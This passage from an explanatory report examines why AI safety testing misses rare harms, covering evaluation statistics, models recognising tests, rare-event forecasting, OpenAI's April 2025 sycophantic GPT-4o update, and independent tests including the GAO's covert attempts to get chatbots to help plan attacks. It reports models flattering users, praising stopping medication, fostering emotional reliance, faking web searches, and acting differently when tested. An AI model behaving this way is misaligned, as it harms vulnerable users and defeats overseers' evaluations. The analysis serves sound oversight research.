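For rare harms, it is often more practical to have people read every reply the grader flags. A small team can read 1,089 replies and confirm about 90 bad answers to learn from, but it won't find the ten that the grader missed.

### What an A/B test would need

Suppose the old model gives a bad answer in 0.1% of relevant conversations and the new one in 0.2%. The usual formula for the size of each group in an A/B test is:

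n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (called 80% power). For this doubling, n is about 24,000 conversations per group. The company would expect roughly 24 bad answers in one group and 48 in the other.

A large company could manage that many conversations, but they all have to be relevant. If one conversation in a thousand is about stopping medication, each group needs 24 million conversations in total. The estimate also depends on perfect grading. The grader described above would flag 1.09% of the old model's answers and 1.18% of the new one's, and detecting a difference that small would take about 220,000 relevant conversations per group.

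Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't depend on the grader, but they may miss the harm. If users rate one conversation in fifty, about one of the new model's 48 bad answers will get a rating, and someone like the boy may well give it a thumbs-up. Any injury comes later, when he is no longer looking at the rating buttons. Collecting more ratings won't fix this, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of what users liked.

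### Failure under attack and failure in ordinary use

The failure rate users experience is an average across all their prompts, weighted by how often they send each kind. A red team chooses prompts that are likely to cause failures, so its failure rate reflects a quite different mix of prompts. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time but only one conversation in 100,000 contains anything like it, it adds 0.0006 percentage points to the overall rate.

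Williams, Sheahan and colleagues work at OpenAI, so in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* they could compare failure rates on hard test prompts with rates in real use. The company's "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave, which makes them harder than ordinary prompts, much as red-team attacks are. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts. In ordinary ChatGPT use it produced harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies, a rate some 330 times lower. No single factor converts one rate into the other, though, because GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime but gave disallowed help of that kind in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

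The hard prompts also predicted poorly whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and scores on the hard prompts correctly predicted the direction in seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the scores could not reflect any change. Hard prompts are still useful for showing that a failure is possible and for checking a fix.

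### Long conversations

If each reply independently carries a 0.1% risk of being harmful, a conversation with forty replies carries a risk of about 4%. But replies aren't independent. If the assistant tells a boy that his decision sounds mature, that sentence becomes part of the input for every later reply. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long exchanges. Suppose the risk is 0.01% for each of the first twenty replies and 1% for each of the next twenty. Tests that use only opening messages would measure a risk of 0.01%, but about 18% of forty-reply conversations would contain at least one harmful answer.

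Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that fixed tests cannot capture harms that emerge through sustained interaction, and they want experiments in which people actually use the model. They focus mainly on users who intend harm. Such experiments are harder to run for users in crisis, because no one can ethically recruit distressed teenagers to see whether a chatbot makes them worse. Simulated users are the obvious substitute, but the result then depends on how well one model imitates a distressed teenager. These simulations also take more computation, since a forty-reply conversation requires at least forty times as many replies as a single question and still counts as only one independent trial.

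### Models that recognise a test

More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. The 3/n bound then applies only to its behaviour during testing, and users may get harmful answers at a different rate.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, so real conversations with a homework helper may look more like tests than most real conversations do.

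A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that ability, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it believed it was being evaluated. They found such signs in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, which check whether the model covertly pursues its own goals, and in 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, an outside evaluator who studied OpenAI's o3 model said that some of the training meant to improve its behaviour had at least doubled its awareness of being tested.

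Most of this evidence comes from tests of deception, mathematics and programming, which don't look much like a chat about antidepressants. A test built from real conversations gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that many of the company's own tests use real conversations and don't have this problem.

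### Forecasting from small samples

Because millions of test runs are expensive, some researchers try to estimate rates too low to observe directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led from Anthropic, defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a harmful reply. Much of the danger after launch comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the study found that these highest probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of prompts increases.

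Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 test prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so the logarithm fell by a third when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a third, the logarithm for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will be about 6.1, a probability of roughly one in 460. For the riskiest of 100,000 it will be about 4.1, or one in 60. The developer would then expect one of the 100,000 prompts to fail about once in 60 tries, without having seen a failure in testing. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test set and extends it.

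Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to decide whether a risk needs more work before launch. The forecasts assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the testers did, and the study checked them only on sets of prompts up to about a thousand times the size of the test set.

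The method needs a good estimate of each elicitation probability, which can itself take thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce that cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, and collect replies from the altered version. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model was 200 times as likely as the original to produce a reply, that reply counts as 1/200 of a failure:

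estimated rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under original model / probability under altered model]

This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy, though only on 20 leading questions and two small models. The method requires access to the model's internals, so the original developer could use it but the homework company could not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes a related approach that also works inside the model, and suggests using its estimates in the Anthropic forecasts.

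*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. A program generates prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, varies them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long replies. But a formula assembles the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often something happens in real use. They also tested only for wasteful behaviour, such as overlong or repetitive text, and not for anything that could injure a user.

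### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests a new model on messages from real users. Its researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After launch, the researchers run the same graders on real replies and compare the rates of misbehaviour with their forecasts. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, but before looking at the results from real use.

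OpenAI reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. In the 13 cases where the rate changed a lot, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with seven for the hard prompts. Replay did less well when compared with simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. Its advantage appeared mainly where rates changed a lot, which is when a company most needs the warning.

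One of the misses concerned emotional reliance, an important harm for consumer products. Replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage it in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than its predecessor's 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. The largest error concerned a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This happened 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

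Replay also needs large samples to detect rare behaviour. OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even above that limit, the counts are small. The forecast for unsafe replies about self-harm was 5.5 per 100,000, or 11 replies in a sample of 200,000. With so few, the true rate could be from about half to nearly twice the forecast. Finding a new kind of problem takes even more data. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice one only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new problems more common than about 0.003%. For the same number of trials with no failures, 3/n gives a limit of about 0.0004%.

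The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Like shadow mode, replay can also miss harm that builds up over many messages, because it generates only one new reply per conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments, but those were estimates of average rates.

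Outside testers can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. Forecasts were much worse for faults involving tools and multi-step tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have only one or two user messages, so a tester who relied on WildChat would rarely see a user who had been writing for hours.

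## Why did a flawed ChatGPT update pass its tests in April 2025?

The flaw in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was common, unlike harmful flaws that escape testing because they are rare. Within two days of the launch, users were complaining that ChatGPT praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI's tests missed this because none measured flattery, and the company trusted those tests over staff who thought the new model felt wrong.

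### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff then spent two days watching early use and feedback, but the update had already reached everyone. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's two reports on the episode.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the episode for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In another widely shared exchange, ChatGPT congratulated someone for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication, much as the homework helper did with the boy's antidepressants.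 OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly without retraining the model. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

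The version OpenAI restored also had problems. Employees called the withdrawn update HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that a system prompt influences replies less than training does.

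### Changes that looked good separately

In its first report, OpenAI blamed the flaw on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer report on 2 May, it explained how that could have happened. OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to training separately, combine the promising ones into a single model, and evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

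A small invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose training scores each reply like this:

total score = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × approval signal

An honest reply to the boy gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.4 from the approval signal. A flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.25, the honest reply still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. A second change that also adds 0.25 looks equally safe when engineers test it alone. With both changes, w is 0.5 and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, so training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI's reports don't include the actual weights.

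OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the teams who examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but neither of OpenAI's reports describes removing the changes one at a time, which is how engineers would normally separate their effects.

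### What each check measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, including those on behaviour. The company later admitted that they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discourages it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's habit of echoing the user), but the launch process did not yet include their work.

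A test for flattery would not have needed many conversations. If the old version flattered users in 15% of suitable conversations and the new one in 30%, the usual formula for comparing two groups gives about 120 conversations per version to detect the difference. The real rates are unknown, but a test that size should easily detect a change that users notice over a weekend. The safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI would not have helped, because they dealt mostly with malicious users rather than people making ordinary requests, such as asking for an opinion on a café.

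The flaw looked like a success in the A/B test. Several candidate versions had scored well on intelligence and safety, and OpenAI tried a handful of them on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had some reason to distrust daily return as a measure. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study shows that frequent return is a poor sign that someone is doing well, but it doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

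Warnings also came from outside OpenAI in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and was not yet checking conversations for signs of psychological distress.

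OpenAI reports that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the newspaper, a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and used over-the-top language to validate users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the discussion was under way before the launch, the warning was much more specific than OpenAI's wording suggests.

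### Why the company launched, and why that was wrong

The update had good test results, but a few testers had doubts about it. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. A week later, the company described this decision as "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had been noticing something its other measurements missed.

The decision to launch despite doubts was easier to defend at the time than it seems now. The A/B test reflected many users, while the doubts came from a few employees, who are not typical users and might have disliked any change of tone. The offline evaluations also agreed with the A/B test.

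The agreement between the offline evaluations and the A/B test should have counted for little. A good test result is evidence against a suspected flaw only if the test could have found it. The offline evaluations did not measure flattery, and the A/B test rewarded it, so neither result contradicted the testers. Comparing the new version with its predecessor may also have hidden part of the problem, because the predecessor already flattered people. A model can get much worse through a series of small changes, which is a reason to keep comparing new versions with the same older one.

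### How much weight should a bad feeling carry?

A tester's unease is not always enough reason for OpenAI to cancel a launch. Doubts that prove right are remembered, but people rarely write about updates that felt odd and turned out fine. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its testers raise false alarms, so any figure would be a guess.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural flaw, and that a tester feels uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. The tester will then raise 23 alarms, of which 4 are correct and 19 false. A company that treated each alarm as a veto would stop almost a quarter of its launches, about five-sixths of them without good reason. If it stopped a launch only when two testers, judging separately, both had doubts, there would be about 7 alarms, nearly half of them correct, but it would miss about two of the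 five flawed updates instead of one. Testers who share a Slack channel don't judge separately, so these figures wouldn't apply to them.

A short delay does much less harm than a veto. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so alarms at this rate would cause roughly one delay a year. If one alarm in six is correct, and the extra checks reliably find the flaw, a delay is worthwhile whenever a flawed launch would do more than six times as much harm as the delay. A product with 500 million weekly users easily meets that condition when the delay lasts a few days.

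A workable rule might therefore let any experienced tester delay a launch until a fixed deadline. The tester would first compare 20 pairs of replies, one from the old version and one from the new, and pick the odd one in each pair without knowing which is which. Someone guessing would pick the new version in 15 or more pairs about 2% of the time, so a score that high would suggest a real difference, though not necessarily a harmful one. The tester would then write down what seems wrong and who it could hurt, and colleagues would turn this into a few hundred test conversations. The launch would resume if the new version did no worse on them than the old one. If nobody could build a test before the deadline, a named manager could still launch but would have to record why.

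In April 2025, the complaint that HH was too eager to validate people would have been specific enough to test. The rule would work less well for a doubt nobody can put into words, and testers may stop speaking up if their colleagues resent delays. Recording every alarm and how it turned out would at least replace the guesses above with measured rates.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In April 2025, OpenAI measured whether users liked the model but not how often it flattered them. By August, OpenAI had built a sycophancy test and reported scores of 0.145 for the GPT-4o version then in use and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

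The card gives no score for HH, so it doesn't show whether the new test would have stopped the April launch. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. If the grader in the test resembled the one used in training, some of the improvement may only reflect the model learning to avoid what that grader penalizes. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now but warns that it becomes more dangerous when users no longer notice it.

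Later cards for ChatGPT's everyday models have no section on sycophancy. These are OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March, its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and the card it published in August 2026 for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. They report on emotional reliance and mental health, which overlap with sycophancy but aren't the same thing. For example, a model can praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it. OpenAI may still test for flattery internally, but readers of these cards cannot tell whether ChatGPT flatters people more or less than it did in August 2025.

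OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The company has partly kept this promise. Its models for agent work now go through alignment evaluations that can block wide internal use, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour. The record for everyday chat is more mixed. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI replayed real conversations with it and found that some kinds of deception were more common than with its predecessor and others were less common. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in invented facts to a possible measurement error, which OpenAI planned to investigate after the launch.

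OpenAI has also continued to give good results from live users more weight than bad results from other tests. It released GPT-5.3 Instant, which did worse than its predecessor on the company's self-harm tests, after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable self-harm replies. It did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In conversations with simulated users, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's self-harm policy had risen from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant change. Sol still did better on that test than the versions of GPT-5.5 Instant from before June.

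These decisions differ from the one in April 2025 because the online experiments measured harmful replies as well as user satisfaction. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, so a worse score on them does not necessarily mean more harm in ordinary use. But finding no increase in harmful replies is reassuring only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. Detecting an increase in rare harms can require tens of thousands of relevant conversations per group, and OpenAI gives no sample size in its account of either experiment. It released both models while promising to investigate why the offline and online results disagreed. Those releases are hard to reconcile with its May 2025 promise to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", though OpenAI never promised that every bad score would stop a release.

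OpenAI has done better at telling people about its updates. In 2025 it admitted that it didn't announce the April update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little information. The August 2026 card includes scores for two smaller updates, from May and June. The GPT-5.3 Instant card reports that the model had become worse at handling medical emergencies, especially at judging when to ask for more context before referring someone. OpenAI had also promised an "alpha" phase for users who wanted to comment before a launch. Nearly 200 partners served a similar purpose by trying GPT-5.5 early, but they were not ordinary users.

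OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction depends on how it measures satisfaction. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH did well on that measure. After GPT-5 arrived, some users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* acknowledges that GPT-5.1 scored lower than later models on emotional reliance and mental health. The timing does not prove that the growth target caused the lower scores.

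Outside tests support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and giving advice suited to a particular condition. It still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation, although OpenAI said its safeguards for long conversations had become more reliable. The MIT team found clear improvement in simulated mental health crises but weaker answers to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests compared models, so they can't show whether OpenAI's launch process had improved. In 2026, MIT researchers also reported that features that adapt an assistant to one person over repeated sessions can increase flattery. In 2025, OpenAI had suspected that ChatGPT's memory sometimes had a similar effect, and customers can now choose a "friendly" personality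 for ChatGPT.

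## What do independent testers find that the companies missed?

OpenAI chose the questions, graders and pass marks for most of the ChatGPT tests described so far. An independent tester makes those choices itself and can publish a bad result without the company's consent. A firm that a developer pays to attack its model under the developer's instructions is a contractor. Funding alone doesn't determine whether a tester is independent. OpenAI's non-profit foundation partly funds the Youth AI Safety Institute, the arm of Common Sense Media that tested ChatGPT for Teens, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI could correct facts in a draft of that assessment but had no say in the findings, and the institute gave the product its worst rating.

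### Governments test some models before release

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines some new models before their public release. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In May 2026, the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. These agreements give government scientists access to unreleased models to assess their risks, according to Rozen and Godoy's *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. Within a week, the department had removed the details from its website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

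Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a second arrangement, added by an executive order of 2 June 2026. Agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer gives the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it to other trusted partners.

None of this lets the government stop a launch. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any licensing or "preclearance" requirement, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder points out that a mandate would also favour large, well-funded companies.

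Outsiders can't judge how strict the US government's reviews are. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Five Democratic senators had already complained about opaque standards in a letter that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office described in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some models before release, by agreement with their developers, but it cannot block a launch.

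These reviews deal mainly with security, so they leave companies to catch most everyday harms. A test of hacking ability can't show whether a model praises a boy for stopping his antidepressants. The American framework also covers only models, but many flaws in consumer products come from other parts of the product. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, is a set of prompts, filters, settings and interface features, and its launch did not require a new model.

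### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO published the results on 18 November.

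MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO chose four AI products using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four resisted at some point, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, and the GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable" after consulting experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the plans also contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event.

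The investigators used the products as customers do, so they also tested the companies' monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

Anthropic objected that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between products, and the GAO agreed. Each product faced one scenario, and with one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be as low as 5% at the 95% confidence level. The tests do show that a determined person could get past each product's safeguards. They covered the kind of harm that companies' own blocking evaluations have concentrated on, so even the best-tested area had gaps.

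Anthropic also objected that the GAO had no comparison group working with only a search engine. Without one, the GAO could not measure how much the chatbots helped, which limits what the results show about danger to the public. The GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and said three fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was about 0.9%. Even if that rate is accurate, it doesn't contradict the GAO's result, because an attacker may need only a few bad replies and can combine them with harmless ones. A company that scores replies one at a time can report a low failure rate for a conversation in which the attacker got what they wanted.

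All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model refused the prompts behind the three bad responses, but nobody outside the company has verified this. The GAO did not publish its prompts because it did not want others to copy the methods, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests on newer versions. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked the GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

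### A before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, before the Youth AI Safety Institute had a chance to test it, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute published its assessment seven weeks later. Many teenagers could use the product in the meantime. By OpenAI's own count, nearly 1.2 million used one feature, its interactive visuals for mathematics and science, in a single week.

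The institute had tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August, so it could send the same prompts again after the launch. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period, including 390 about mental health. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of these 390 called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

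| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The three-point fall in replies that included any resource could easily be chance. With 201 prompts in each period, random variation can produce a difference of about eight points. The other changes are slightly too large to explain that way if the prompts are independent, but many prompts belonged to sequences about a single condition, so the evidence is weaker. Some changes within a single topic were much larger. On depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

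The comparison can't show that the teen mode caused these changes, because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's default model in August. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it could not separate the effects of the new model from those of the new settings. The result after launch matters whatever the cause, because only about three-quarters of the replies offered a crisis resource, and the institute's threshold for severe harms is 95%.

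OpenAI's tests could miss this problem if they looked only for forbidden content. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not provide self-harm methods. Common Sense Media's clinical reviewers judged many of the crisis replies to be sound. In one, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie number to a girl with signs of an eating disorder.

Tests for forbidden content would not detect missing questions either. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. After the launch, only 13% of replies contained a question, and replies overall were about half as long. A company that measured only length and tone might have counted the change as an improvement.

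Some replies also seemed to go against OpenAI's written aim that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that such humanlike language is unhelpful for children and probably for adults too.

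### Simulated patients and missing alerts

ChatGPT can alert a parent when a teenager's messages suggest serious danger, if the family has linked their accounts. OpenAI employees review flagged messages first, and the company aims to alert parents within an hour. To test this, the institute's testers played four fictional teenagers, each with a backstory and instructions for how the crisis should worsen. One was a 17-year-old who had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and now felt faint after sports practice.

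The testers used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent account. They wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

After the tests, OpenAI told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a family links its accounts. OpenAI also believes that technical errors kept alerts from working properly, according to Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026). Common Sense Media checked and found that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not, but it does not say how many. The number matters because if only four accounts had passed it, for example, a system that works half the time could still have sent no alerts.

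In its wider testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. That could be true, but four alerts are little evidence, and those accounts had presumably also been linked for much longer. The test did reveal a delay that parents needed to know about. A mother who links the accounts because her son's messages worry her would probably expect the alerts to work that evening. OpenAI has since added the three-hour requirement to its help pages.

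Several of the other flaws were also in the software around the model. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sometimes saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the product never switched those accounts to the teen version. In another conversation, after a tester described going four days without sleep and hearing voices, a pop-up asked which of two replies they preferred. A test that only sends prompts to the model and scores its replies would not reveal either problem.

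The assessment has other limits. Testers played the teenagers, all the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the institute did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed. Its percentages cover only replies to its own prompts, so they don't measure how often real teenagers get an inadequate reply.

### The same gaps in other products

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It reported that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but failed systematically on other conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. OpenAI's standard tests had a similar gap until October 2025. In July 2026 the institute reported a similar weakness in Google Search's AI features, which repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis, according to CSBA's *New risk assessment of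 AI features included in Google Search details concerns*.

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that AI therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots, though apps that involved licensed professionals did better. In its tests of mental health apps for teenagers, the institute also saw explicit disclosures lead to a call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Faster alerts are possible, then, although presumably harder to provide for ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

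Testers can also check what happens when people outside the intended audience use a product. Duffy (2025), in *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps*, reports on tests of Character.AI, Replika and Nomi by Common Sense Media and Stanford University researchers. The testers found that these apps, which offer conversations with invented characters, readily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. Replika and Nomi replied that their products are only for adults. A company that tests only with adult users in mind can miss how its product behaves with teenagers.

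Companies that make toys with built-in chatbots can't argue that their products weren't intended for children. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists AI toys as an unacceptable risk, the same rating it gave ChatGPT for Teens.

### Why nobody knows what share of flaws escapes

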